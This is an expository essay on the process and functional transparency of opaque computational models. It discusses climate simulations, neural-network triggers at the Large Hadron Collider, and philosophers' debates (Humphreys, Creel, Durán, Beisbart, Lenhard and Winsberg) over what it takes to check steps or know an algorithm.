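# Functional and process transparency of opaque computational models

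## Opaque computational models and why people want to see inside them

A computational model is a computer program that people use to work out how something behaves or to sort cases of it. Its subject might be next century's rainfall, the debris of a particle collision, or a patient's symptoms. Many such models are opaque. People can see the input and the output, but the steps between them are too many to follow or mean nothing to the person following them. Philosophers of science have asked for at least two kinds of transparency. Process transparency means being able to inspect and check the steps that lead from input to output. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm, stated as high-level rules, those steps carry out. Whether inspecting all the steps is enough to learn the algorithm depends partly on how the models work.

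### Simulations and neural networks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. In climate modelling, for example, physicists have equations for how air and water move and carry heat, but nobody can solve them exactly for a whole planet. So modellers divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes, and time into short steps. For each box the program stores values such as temperature, pressure and wind speed, and at every time step it computes new values from the old ones in that box and its neighbours. A model with a million boxes and half-hour steps, for example, would need about 1.75 trillion box updates to simulate a century, each made up of many small calculations.

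Only part of a climate model's program comes from physics. Clouds are smaller than the model's grid boxes, so modellers represent them with a simpler formula, and may choose the numbers in it for reasons that are neither mathematical nor theoretical. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2019) describes climate models as also being made up of sub-models for atmospheric circulation, cloud reflectivity, ocean currents, sea and land ice, and vegetation, which modellers add over the years and adjust to fit one another.

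A neural network starts from no equations about its subject at all. It is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A first layer of units receives the list. Each unit multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and puts the total through a simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative totals with zero). The results become the input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer delivers the output, perhaps a probability that the photograph contains a dog. Duarte, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics*, write the whole operation for layer *m* in one line:

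$$x_m = g_m(W_{m,m-1}\,x_{m-1} + b_m)$$

Here $x_{m-1}$ is the list of numbers arriving from the previous layer, $W_{m,m-1}$ the table of weights, $b_m$ the constants and $g_m$ the fixed function.

Engineers typically start with random weights, run the network on many examples, and let a training procedure, rather than a person, adjust the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors.

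An opaque model can be small enough to calculate by hand. In *Opening the black box of neural nets*, Roxlo and Reece (2018) trained a network to tell top quarks from a hypothetical partner particle. It has 19 inputs and eleven layers between input and output, the widest with 128 units, and needs roughly 13,700 multiplications per collision. A person with a calculator, doing one every ten seconds, would finish in about 38 hours. This would be impractical for larger networks, but the small network's opacity has little to do with its size.

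### Function, algorithm, program, run

When people ask how a model works, they may be asking about any of four things. A simple example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100, is enough to show how the four differ.

The *input-output function* is the pairing of each input with its output. When the task is to sum the numbers from 1 to *n*, the function pairs 10 with 55 and 100 with 5,050. It does not specify how the output is computed from the input.

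An *algorithm* is a procedure for computing a function. One algorithm for summing the whole numbers from 1 to 100 starts at zero and adds each number in turn. Another uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050. The formula works because writing the numbers from 1 to 100 above the same numbers from 100 down to 1 gives a hundred columns that each add up to 101. The two rows together total 10,100, and one row is half of that. Both algorithms compute the same function for every *n*, so a table of inputs and outputs, however long, can't show which one a machine is using, but timing the machine might.

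A *program* is a text in a programming language that carries out the algorithm. Programmers can write repeated addition in Python or C, and arrange the parts in different ways, without changing the algorithm. A program can also contain errors that the algorithm doesn't. If a programmer sets aside a single byte for the running total, the total wraps round to zero each time it passes 255, and the program prints 186.

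A *run* is one execution of the program on one machine with one input. Even if the algorithm and the program are both correct, a run will print 5,051 instead of 5,050 if a memory fault flips the last binary digit of the answer.

The term "functional transparency" can mislead. Creel uses it to mean knowledge of the algorithm, which a person could lack even if they knew the whole input-output function.

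The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, drew similar distinctions for anything that processes information, whether brain or machine. His top level describes what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level describes how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and the algorithm that turns one into the other. The bottom level describes the hardware, which might be neurons or silicon. Creel draws on Marr, likening functional transparency to his middle level and knowledge of a particular run to his bottom one. Marr has no separate level for the program text, but anyone concerned about software needs one because the single-byte mistake was in that text.

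### Being right and knowing why

Someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 twice on a calculator, and gets 5,050 both times, knows that the result is right but may have no idea why it is half of 100 × 101. Pairing the numbers (1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on) explains why, and also gives the sum up to 1,000 or any other number. But a person who understands the pairing can still get a wrong total from a faulty calculator. People may therefore want to see inside a model to be sure its results are right or to understand them, and it isn't obvious that one method serves both purposes.

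People who build simulations check them in two ways. *Verification* is showing that the program correctly computes what it was meant to compute. *Validation* is showing that the results fit the part of the world the model represents well enough for the purpose at hand. Suppose an architect uses the summing program to count the seats in a theatre with a hundred rows, assuming that the first row has one seat and each later row has one more than the row in front. If the program prints 5,050, it has computed the right sum. But if each row actually has two more seats than the row in front, the model is wrong about the theatre, and checking the addition will not reveal the error.

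For a climate model, verification means checking whether the numbers come close to the true solution of the model's equations. Nobody has the true solution, so modellers shrink the grid boxes and time steps and check whether the output converges. Validation means comparing the output with measurements, where they exist. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, doubts that modellers can separate the two so neatly in practice. They sometimes choose equations partly because the flaws in them cancel out errors that the grid introduces, and then it is hard to say what it would mean for the equations and the solution to be right separately. That seems correct as a description of the practice, but it leaves the two questions distinct. For a neural network, even defining verification is difficult, since nobody wrote down equations for it to solve.

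### Reasons for wanting transparency

Creel begins from the fact that people want to see inside opaque computational models. Scientists complain when a new method is harder to follow than the one it replaced. Computer scientists have built a large research field around the problem. Doctors often decline to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even programs shown to reduce error. But a patient might be better off with a doctor who used such a program without asking for reasons, and the wish for reasons doesn't by itself show that they are worth the additional errors.

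Creel therefore argues that people are right to want transparency, and gives two reasons. One is its role in scientific explanation. On several leading accounts, explaining something scientifically means identifying its parts and showing how they interact to produce the result, which a person who sees only inputs and outputs cannot do. Creel makes this argument conditional on accepting such an account.

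The other reason to look inside a model is to detect artifacts, which are results that come from a fault or quirk of the computation and not from the thing under study. If a simulated storm track drifts north, the modeller needs to know whether the drift comes from the modelled physics or from the grid. Often the result can't be obtained without a computer, so looking inside the model is one of the few ways to check it. This argument is harder to reject than the first, and it doesn't depend on a theory of explanation.

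Both worries turn up in Creel's main example, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Bunches of protons meet there 40 million times a second, and Duarte and colleagues put the data rates at its two general-purpose detectors, CMS and ATLAS, at hundreds of terabytes per second. Nobody can store that much, so at CMS a first filter, the Level-1 trigger, cuts the 40 million events a second to 100,000. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that the trigger makes this 99.75% reduction within 3.8 microseconds. Vami (2026) writes in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that "an event rejected online can never be recovered."

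Conventional triggers apply rules that physicists wrote, for example that the sprays of particles in an event must carry more than a certain total momentum. When Creel was writing, CMS physicists were considering using neural networks instead. Cécile Germain, a computer scientist, described physicists as seeing the change as "a nightmare", though Creel attributes the phrase to some of the physicists themselves. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Called In to Tackle LHC Data Deluge*, from December 2015, Germain explained that many physicists were anxious about using opaque criteria to throw away data that might contain huge discoveries.

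Creel also quotes Roxlo and Reece as saying that a certain classifier would be of "limited usefulness" for insight into new physics. They were imagining a network that distinguishes real collisions from simulated ones, rather than a filter. Suppose it marks a handful of real events as quite unlike the simulation. Those events might be a sign of unknown particles, or the simulation might be bad at that sort of event. A researcher who doesn't know why the network picked them out would have to redo much of the work by hand to find out which. The example therefore concerns both explanation and artifacts, and would even if the network never misclassified anything.

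Events since then have been milder than the nightmare. Two learned filters now run in the CMS Level-1 trigger. CMS trained them on randomly chosen collisions, and they keep whatever looks unusual by comparison; during 2024, by Vami's account, they selected more than four billion events. But they extend the targeted triggers and do not replace them, as Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, points out. A poor judgement by one of these networks mostly means a missed chance to save something extra. (LHCb, a neighbouring experiment, was already letting machine learning decide which data to keep in 2015, though it mostly studies particles that physicists know about.)

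Physicists have also become more specific about what they need to understand. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) argue that a trigger's individual decisions can stay unexplained if physicists understand its overall strategy well enough to judge which kinds of event it covers and how its choices might bias later analysis. But when a network flags an excess of strange events as a possible discovery, they argue that someone must be able to say what is strange about them, because a small *p*-value alone can't distinguish new physics from a detector fault.

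### What remains when nothing is hidden

Some models are opaque for more ordinary reasons, such as a company keeping its code secret or a scientist using off-the-shelf software from a field she never trained in. Creel sets these cases aside because they don't affect skilled people who have full access to the system. Disclosure would presumably solve the first problem and training the second.

A European court case suggests that disclosing an algorithm may explain less than people hope. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment. The court held that European data protection law gives people in her position a right to an explanation.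 It added that the firm could not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, "such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the decision in detail, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The court was thinking of an ordinary customer, and its ruling leaves open what an expert could learn from the same material. The physicist with a calculator and 38 hours to spare is much better placed. The physicist can see every weight, can do each multiplication easily, and ends up with a complete list of numbers leading from the collision to the model's output. Would being able to check every step this way give people what they wanted?

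## Process transparency: inspecting and checking the steps

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave this debate its main terms in *Extending Ourselves*, his 2004 book on computational science. In the central passage, quoted in *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021), Humphreys calls the path from a simulation's initial state to its final one "epistemically opaque" because people can't directly inspect and verify most of the steps. He calls the opposite condition epistemic transparency. *Epistemic* means having to do with knowledge, but knowing the algorithm is also a matter of knowledge, so "process transparency" is a clearer name for this condition.

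Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, quotes the definition of transparency from the same book, which says that a model is transparent to people who can break the process between its inputs and outputs into modular steps, each "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with the others." The steps must be acceptable in combination because steps that are correct individually can still produce a wrong result together. For example, if a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 but has only one byte for its running total, its 23rd step correctly adds 23 to 253 and gets 276. But the byte stores 20, so the next step starts from the wrong number. Someone who checked only the additions, and not how the program stored each total, would miss the error.

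### Humphreys's definitions

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity for processes of any kind. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if there is at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" that X doesn't know at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X," for X to know them all. A process can therefore be essentially opaque to X even if each element is easy for X to know on its own.

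The agent need not be human. Humphreys thinks that computers are now better authorities than people on some matters, and that philosophers have been too quick to treat science as something people do with their own minds. People therefore have to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, a difficulty he calls the *anthropocentric predicament*. Opacity can also vary from person to person. A simulation that is opaque to a new doctoral student may be less opaque to the person who wrote it. Essential opacity depends on what kind of being the agent is rather than on such individual differences, so training cannot remove it. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, whether they work alone or in groups.

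Only the first definition mentions a time. The student may not know in October what the program does with its running totals but may know by March, after reading the code and the logs. This makes the plain notion of opacity rather weak. Beisbart objects that something unknown is opaque only if there is a barrier to knowing it, whereas by the first definition an addition sum that nobody has looked at is opaque to everyone. He also objects to defining opacity as the impossibility of knowing, since nobody could then overcome it.

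"Epistemically relevant" is the hardest phrase to define, and Humphreys offers two comparisons. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to write down. Philosophers have also long argued over whether a person using a scientific instrument needs to know what happens inside it before trusting what it displays. Humphreys adds in a footnote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process.

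### Seven million time steps

For simulations he seems to have the individual computations in mind, since he writes that no human can "examine and justify every element of the computational processes" behind the output. It is worth working out how many there are. Beisbart's example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, and he mentions runs of models like it that cover 400 years in time steps of half an hour. A day has 48 half-hours, so such a run has

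$$400 \times 365 \times 48 = 7{,}008{,}000$$

time steps. A person who spent one second on each, eight hours a day, would get through them in 243 days, which is tedious but possible. But with a million grid boxes to update at each time step, the run would contain about seven trillion box updates, and at one second each they would take about 222,000 years without a break.

Seven trillion box updates shared among eight billion people come to 876 each, or about a quarter of an hour's work at one per second. If every update took a thousand calculations at ten seconds each, they would need to work day and night for a little over three months, too long for a weather forecast to be useful. Logic doesn't rule this out, but Humphreys says that no group of people can follow such a computation *in practice*. He calls it "a philosophical fantasy" to suggest, as a colleague had, that people could in principle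 work out any simulation without computers.

Yet in 2004 Humphreys had himself made an in-principle claim, in a passage that Durán reproduces in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*. Humphreys is discussing computationally irreducible processes, roughly those whose outcome nobody can reach by a shorter route than going through the steps. He says that if such a computation were slowed down until a person could in principle examine each step, the process "would become epistemically transparent." He infers that practical constraints, mainly the need for speed, are "the root cause of all epistemic opacity in this area." People can't avoid those constraints, because a climate model that ran at human reading speed would never deliver a result in time to be useful. Humphreys concludes that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science." He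 left open what should replace it, though Creel quotes him as recommending that modellers proceed by trial and error and treat the connection between a model and its solutions as a black box.

### Speed, length and deadlines

Humphreys attributes the difficulty of checking a computation to its speed, but Creel thinks the obstacle is the program's size and complexity. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to follow, yet a person can understand it a moment later by reading the code and the log. Slowing down a long computation doesn't reduce the number of steps to check. Some computer-assisted proofs, for example, split a theorem into thousands of cases. A mathematician could print them all and check them line by line, but if the program were long enough, checking it would take more than a lifetime.

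Beisbart cites a measurement in which one processor took about four hours to simulate a month with a low-resolution version of the climate model HadCM3. If that version used half-hour steps, each step took about ten seconds, which is slow enough for a person to follow them as they happen. The run would still be opaque, because the processor does an enormous number of calculations in those ten seconds.

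Humphreys has a partial defence. Modellers attempt seven trillion updates only because their machines are fast, so speed and length go together. Time also matters when somebody has to act on the result. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) applies the idea to AI and defines it as the inability of whoever is responsible for the decision to survey the steps "in a timely manner". By that definition, the small particle-physics network that takes 38 hours to work through by hand would be opaque to a physicist who needed an answer by the evening, but transparent to one who could wait a week. Creel is still right about climate models, which are much closer to what Humphreys had in mind, because no extension of the deadline would help with the climate run.

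Creel reports that in 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton included a time limit in his definition, calling a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction." Creel considers this an improvement on Humphreys in two respects. A model no longer counts as transparent just because an imaginary reader with unlimited patience could work through it, and the reader has to follow the calculations rather than every line of code. The physics network, with its 13,700 multiplications, is perhaps a borderline case, while a climate model is clearly not simulatable.

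Creel objects that a person who steps through one prediction has followed only one path through the program. Even a huge program may contain a path short enough for anyone to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message. Lipton could instead require that a person be able to follow every path, but there are infinitely many possible inputs, and even knowing that all the paths have been covered requires understanding how the program's parts work together to carry out the algorithm. Creel calls this kind of knowledge structural transparency, and it requires more than checking steps. The objection is strongest against programs with many branches. A plain neural network does the same multiplications in the same order for every input, so a person who can step through one prediction can step through any other.

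### Which steps count

Beisbart points out that people can divide the same simulation run into steps of many sizes. At one extreme, the whole run is a single step, a computation that approximately solves some equations. A step could also be the calculation of one position or velocity at one time, a call to a function built into the programming language, or something finer still.

He uses this to put Humphreys in a dilemma. If the steps are large, such as the complete solution for a given moment, they seem relevant, but scientists can know them, because they are few and their results appear in the output everybody studies. So the simulation isn't opaque. If the steps are tiny, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant. If they aren't, the simulation isn't opaque either, since the definition mentions only relevant elements. Humphreys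 himself allowed that leaving out details can help people understand a process. And he can't say that the relevant steps are whichever ones interest the agent, because then a person could make a simulation transparent by losing interest in its steps.

The part of the dilemma about tiny steps is weaker than the part about large ones. Whether a tiny step is relevant depends on what a person wants to know. A person can ignore nearly every addition when trying to understand why a simulated ocean warms, but not when checking that the figure is right. One bad step may make the figure wrong, as when the single byte turned 5,050 into 186. Most errors would do less harm, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

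Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, had already revised the definition along these lines. They treat a computation as an argument that justifies its result, and the epistemically relevant elements as the steps of that argument. In a simulation, the premises are the model's equations and starting conditions, and the conclusion is the output. An agent may lack *access* to the steps, perhaps because the machine generates and discards them too fast for her to follow. Or she may have access but be unable to *survey* them, meaning to check them all in a finite time that suits an agent like her. They call a process opaque to an agent who "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps."

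The "and" in that definition should be an "or". Taken literally, the definition makes a climate simulation transparent to any modeller who has a complete log of it, because she has access to every step, even though she couldn't check them all in her lifetime. Durán and Formanek can't mean this, because they note that a person with full access would usually still be unable to check every step.

How much a person has to check depends on what she already knows. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. A person who knows how it works may take its result as justified without going through its insides every time. If someone who knew all the circuitry of a computer wrote a program in machine code to print "hello world", the run would not be opaque to her, because she could justify every step. Durán and Formanek give "impossible" in the definition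 of essential opacity a common-sense reading, on which people have limited time, space and mental capacity. If only contradictions were impossible, the climate run would not be essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in a person checking seven trillion box updates.

Beisbart agrees that this escapes his dilemma. The whole run is too long to check by hand, however someone divides it into steps. Large steps don't help, because checking that a simulated climate state is correct requires checking the small calculations that produced it.

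Beisbart also objects that modellers learn from the revised definition only that they can't do verification by hand, which they already know and which is why they test their programs on problems with known solutions. He also finds the definition too narrow, since a person who had checked every step might still not understand the outcome. Both objections seem correct, but they count against the definition as an account of everything people mean by opacity. It is still the best available account of what it takes to check the steps. Beisbart adds that even a complete check would provide only verification, not validation. Durán and Formanek themselves don't think that trust in simulations should wait for such a check, and base it on the reliability of the process instead.

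### More opaque and less opaque

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that Humphreys's definitions leave room for degrees, although they read like yes-or-no tests. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or to the same person at different times, and one simulation can be more opaque than another to the same person. Essential opacity then becomes a lower limit. An agent of a given kind may be able to reduce a process's opacity to that limit, but not below it.

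San Pedro's example is a pendulum. If θ is the angle between the string and the vertical, *L* the length of the string and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the pendulum obeys the equation

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0.$$

For large swings, San Pedro says, standard methods don't solve it, and a computer has to approximate the motion numerically. For small swings, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ (measured in radians). Putting θ in place of sin θ gives an equation that physics students learn to solve early on. If somebody lets the pendulum go from rest at an angle $\theta_0$, the solution is

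$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cos\left(\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\;t\right).$$

A person can follow every line of this derivation. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has made an opaque process transparent, and that therefore not every computer simulation must be opaque to humans.

San Pedro answers the objection that a formula is no longer a computer simulation by arguing that simulation in a broad sense includes choosing and simplifying the model as well as doing the calculations. San Pedro leaves open a second objection, that the expert knowledge behind the simplification may itself be hard to inspect, in which case the opacity has only moved from the machine to the expert.

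For the pendulum this second worry seems slight, because anyone can check how good the approximation is. At 10 degrees θ is about half a percent larger than sin θ, and at 90 degrees it is 57% larger. A bigger problem is that the formula describes only small swings, which are an easier case. A pendulum that starts from 90 degrees takes about 18% longer over each swing than the formula predicts, so anyone studying that pendulum still needs the numerical simulation.

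But the numerical simulation isn't very opaque. Ten seconds of motion in steps of a hundredth of a second makes 1,000 steps. If each step takes five operations, a person with a calculator who does one operation every ten seconds would finish in about 14 hours. Humphreys mentions in a footnote that researchers worked out by hand the first versions of two famous simulations, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation and John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. So San Pedro's conclusion holds, but a simpler argument for it is that some simulations are short.

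### Well-built software

Newman (2015) argues in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* that climate models need not be opaque, despite their length. Newman attributes the opacity of large programs to how people build them, not to their size. Programmers who divide a program into manageable components can find and correct a mistake without searching through everything else. If they throw code together just to get it working, they create what engineers call technical debt, which leaves them or their successors with errors and maintenance later. Newman concludes that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque."

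The main evidence comes from a case study of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (Newman 2015) describes the study in more detail. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects inside a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive from one release to the next. A fifth of the components contained 80% of these multi-component defects. Newman also cites research suggesting that not all climate models are as hard to take apart as some philosophers have claimed.

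The figures are good evidence that the boundaries between components matter for fixing mistakes. They don't show that anyone could check all the steps of a well-built program. Newman calls following every possible path from beginning to end an "impossible feat", but good design makes it unnecessary. Newman and Humphreys are therefore partly addressing different questions. If every calculation is a relevant element, then by the 2009 definition a well-organised climate model is as opaque as a messy one with the same number of calculations. By the 2004 definition, which requires acceptable modular steps, the well-organised model might well count as transparent. Stuart and Nersessian find both kinds of difficulty in computational models of biological systems. No human could verify all the inferences in these models, and the models are also long, formally complex and full of idiosyncratic coding,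 which better engineering could at least reduce.

Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity. They draw on Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute, who describe how programmers practise *information hiding*. A programmer who calls a ready-made square-root function sees the number that goes in and the number that comes out, and deliberately ignores what happens in between, although the machine still needs those details. Creel gives an example of how this can go wrong in Python, whose ready-made functions for integration (finding the area under a curve, for instance) accept several types of data. They may treat some types in a way the programmer doesn't expect, and return a number without any warning.

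This is a fair reply to the claim that well-built software isn't opaque at all. But when one programmer hides details inside a function, another can often look inside and read them, and clean boundaries make it easier to know where to look. People can remove this kind of opacity piece by piece, as needed. That doesn't work for a run of seven trillion box updates, which is too long to follow in full even if every update can be inspected.

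### In the agent or in the system

Humphreys treats opacity as a relation between a process and an agent, and explains essential opacity by the nature of the agent. Greif notes that other writers treat it as a property of the system itself. Greif reads Humphreys as saying that even essential opacity depends on circumstances, and lasts only while an agent has no realistic way to overcome certain limits. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) argues that definitions focused on the agent face a practical difficulty, because overcoming the agent's limitations isn't always the best way to deal with opacity.

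Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity doesn't arise from the agent's limitations, doesn't respond to changes in them, and isn't explained by them. Suppose a program overwrites its intermediate values as it runs, and a memory fault changes one of them halfway through. After the run, even a cleverer or longer-lived investigator couldn't find out what happened at that step, because there is no record to examine and running the program again would probably not reproduce the fault. To prevent this, the programmers would have to make the program keep a log.

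Humphreys's definition still covers this case, since the process is opaque to every existing agent, but the nature of the agent does not explain the opacity. Alvarado's argument therefore works better against Humphreys's account of where opacity comes from than against the definition. Which of them is right about the climate run is harder to say. Seven trillion updates are too many for humans to check in a lifetime of about eighty years, and either the number of updates or the length of human life could explain why.

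Humphreys later added *representational opacity* to his list of sources. He introduces it in the draft of a later paper, part of which Durán reproduces, and argues that it is important in some deep neural networks. Beisbart quotes a 2017 paper by Alvarado and Humphreys that defines a representation as opaque if it doesn't present a system's states in a way open to "explicit scrutiny, analysis, interpretation, and understanding by humans." A representation can be opaque in this sense no matter how few steps the computation has. A physicist who spends 38 hours on the small network has had access to every step and has surveyed them all, but may still have no idea what the numbers in the fifth layer stand for.

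## Functional transparency: knowing which algorithm is carried out

A physicist who has worked through the small particle-physics network by hand may still lack functional transparency. Creel calls a system functionally transparent when people can know the "high-level, logical rules" by which it turns an input into an output. Creel also describes this as knowing which algorithm the program carries out.

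The two wordings aren't quite equivalent. "The output is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*" is a high-level rule that determines the output for every input, but it states only the input-output function, which is the same for repeated addition and the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The second wording is better because people who know only the function can't trace a wrong answer to its cause. If each stored number gets a single byte, repeated addition up to 100 prints 186, as before. A program that uses the formula multiplies 100 by 101, stores the product 10,100 as 116, halves that and prints 58. Someone who knows only the function can tell that both answers are wrong, but would need to know the algorithm to work out why.

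### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel distinguishes functional transparency from two other kinds. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Creel claims that a person can have any one of the three without the others. If so, Humphreys was wrong to expect that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also reveal the algorithm.

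Most combinations of functional, structural and run transparency are easy to find. Suppose an astronomer uses software that sorts stars by brightness. She knows from the manual that it uses merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the sorted halves. She has never opened the code, so she has functional transparency without structural transparency. She couldn't deduce the code from the algorithm, since many different programs carry out merge sort. The programmer who wrote the software knows both the algorithm and the code, but may never find out if a memory fault swaps two stars during one night's run, and so lacks run transparency. A technician might have a complete record of that run, including the contents of memory at each moment, without being able to tell which sorting method it shows.

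Structural transparency without functional transparency is harder to find. Creel's candidate is a small neural network in which people can follow each unit's response to an image, and in that sense know how the code works, but don't know how the learned algorithm arrives at its classification. Calling this structural transparency stretches the definition. If structural transparency is knowing how the parts of a program carry out its algorithm, then anyone who has it must know what the algorithm is. Nobody can understand how some code carries out merge sort without knowing the method, even if they have never heard its name. With the small network, people have only process transparency, which is weaker. So the three kinds of transparency aren't fully independent, though Creel's disagreement with Humphreys depends only on the weaker point that people can follow all the steps without knowing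 the algorithm.

Programs that no person wrote show most clearly that someone can read code without knowing which algorithm it carries out. In genetic programming, a computer assembles programs from a pool of code fragments and runs them on some task. It keeps the ones that do best, swaps fragments between them, changes other fragments at random, and repeats the cycle many times. The winning program is ordinary code that a programmer can read line by line, but it is often long and unintuitive. Creel says that people may know what class of algorithm it belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself.

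### Kludges

Code can also hide the algorithm even when competent people wrote all of it. *Kludge* is programmers' slang for a local fix that makes a program work for no principled reason, which Creel compares to "the patch on the rubber tire". *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (Lenhard and Winsberg, 2010) made kludges central to the philosophical debate about climate models, which contain many sub-models that modellers have to keep adjusting to one another.

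Creel argues that kludges can change the algorithm. Suppose a model's published description gives the equations that determine how each grid box gains and loses heat. In test runs, the sea off one coast keeps freezing in summer. Nobody can find out why, so a programmer adds a line that warms those boxes slightly at every time step. The description is now false, because the program adds heat that isn't in the equations. A scientist who relied on the description would think that the physics, rather than the added line, kept the coast free of ice.

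Anyone who read the code would discover that line. But if a model had hundreds of such lines, a person who had read them all could state exactly what the program does only by listing the equations and hundreds of exceptions, since no shorter set of rules would cover them. It isn't clear that such a list counts as "high-level" rules. Kludges therefore create two problems. People may not know about them, which better documentation would solve, and the kludges may leave the program without a simple algorithm to know.

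### Which sub-model is to blame

Lenhard and Winsberg were mainly interested in a different kind of knowledge, which they call analytic understanding. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, quotes their criterion that modellers have this understanding when they can identify how far each sub-model contributes to the "various successes and failures" of the whole. Suppose a simulation gets the global temperature right only because its clouds reflect too much sunlight and its oceans release too much heat. Modellers with analytic understanding would know that these two errors cancel out.

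Lenhard and Winsberg think this kind of understanding is impossible, or nearly so, for complex climate models, and kludges are only one of their reasons. Another is that sub-models affect one another throughout a run. The simulated ocean warms the air, the air changes the winds, and the winds push the ocean currents, so modellers can't test the ocean and the atmosphere separately and then combine the results. Modellers also develop each new sub-model by testing it with those already in place, including any errors in them. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, kludges included, which makes the earlier parts hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg argue that this leads to a form of *confirmation holism*, in which a good or bad result counts for or against the model as a whole rather than any part of it. Lenhard's later paper, *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), argues that parameterization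 (the use of simplified formulas, as for clouds), tuning and kludging all weaken the boundaries between sub-models, and that modellers can't entirely avoid any of them.

Modellers sometimes find the part of a model responsible for an error. O'Loughlin describes how scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States gave their model new emissions data, and its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced most of the problem to the components that produce clouds, which respond to aerosols, the fine particles in the air. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that the scientists still didn't know whether the cloud components caused half the error or all of it. O'Loughlin answers that this reply would work against any diagnosis, so Lenhard and Winsberg would have had no reason to look at evidence from climate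 science, as they did.

That evidence has a weakness too, because it comes from projects that compare dozens of models from different institutions. O'Loughlin suggests that keeping track of so many models may be a bigger obstacle than the complexity of any one of them. O'Loughlin also finds it inconsistent to call diagnosis impossible while conceding that scientists had tracked down some errors. This objection counts against the strongest version of the claim, but the abstract of the 2010 paper says that analytic understanding is "either extremely difficult or even impossible", and a diagnosis that took nearly 300 runs fits "extremely difficult" rather well.

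Creel objects to the criterion because people can meet it and still not understand. The example is the economist Ray Fair's 1978 model of elections, in which a strong economy outweighs other factors and gets the party in power reelected. If the prediction succeeds, everyone can say which component is responsible. But political scientists weren't satisfied, because the correlation alone doesn't explain why voters behave this way.

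The conclusion is right, but the example fits awkwardly with Creel's own terms. Fair's model is an equation, and anybody who reads it knows how it turns economic figures into a prediction, so it is functionally transparent by Creel's definition. People don't know the process in the world that the equation summarises, and knowing the model's algorithm wouldn't reveal it. The climate diagnosis supports the same conclusion against Lenhard and Winsberg more directly. Modellers could in principle discover that the cloud components caused the problem by changing the configuration and rerunning the model, without knowing what rules those components follow.

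### When two programs carry out the same algorithm

If people can know which algorithm a program carries out, it should be possible to say when two programs carry out the same one. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition and called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) agree in *When are two algorithms the same?*, arguing that no exact rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

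One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until a division leaves no remainder. For 1,000 and 3, this takes two divisions. Dividing 1,000 by 3 leaves 1, and dividing 3 by 1 leaves nothing, so the answer is 1. Euclid himself subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal, which takes 335 subtractions for 1,000 and 3. Mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, even though the second is slower and doesn't require division.

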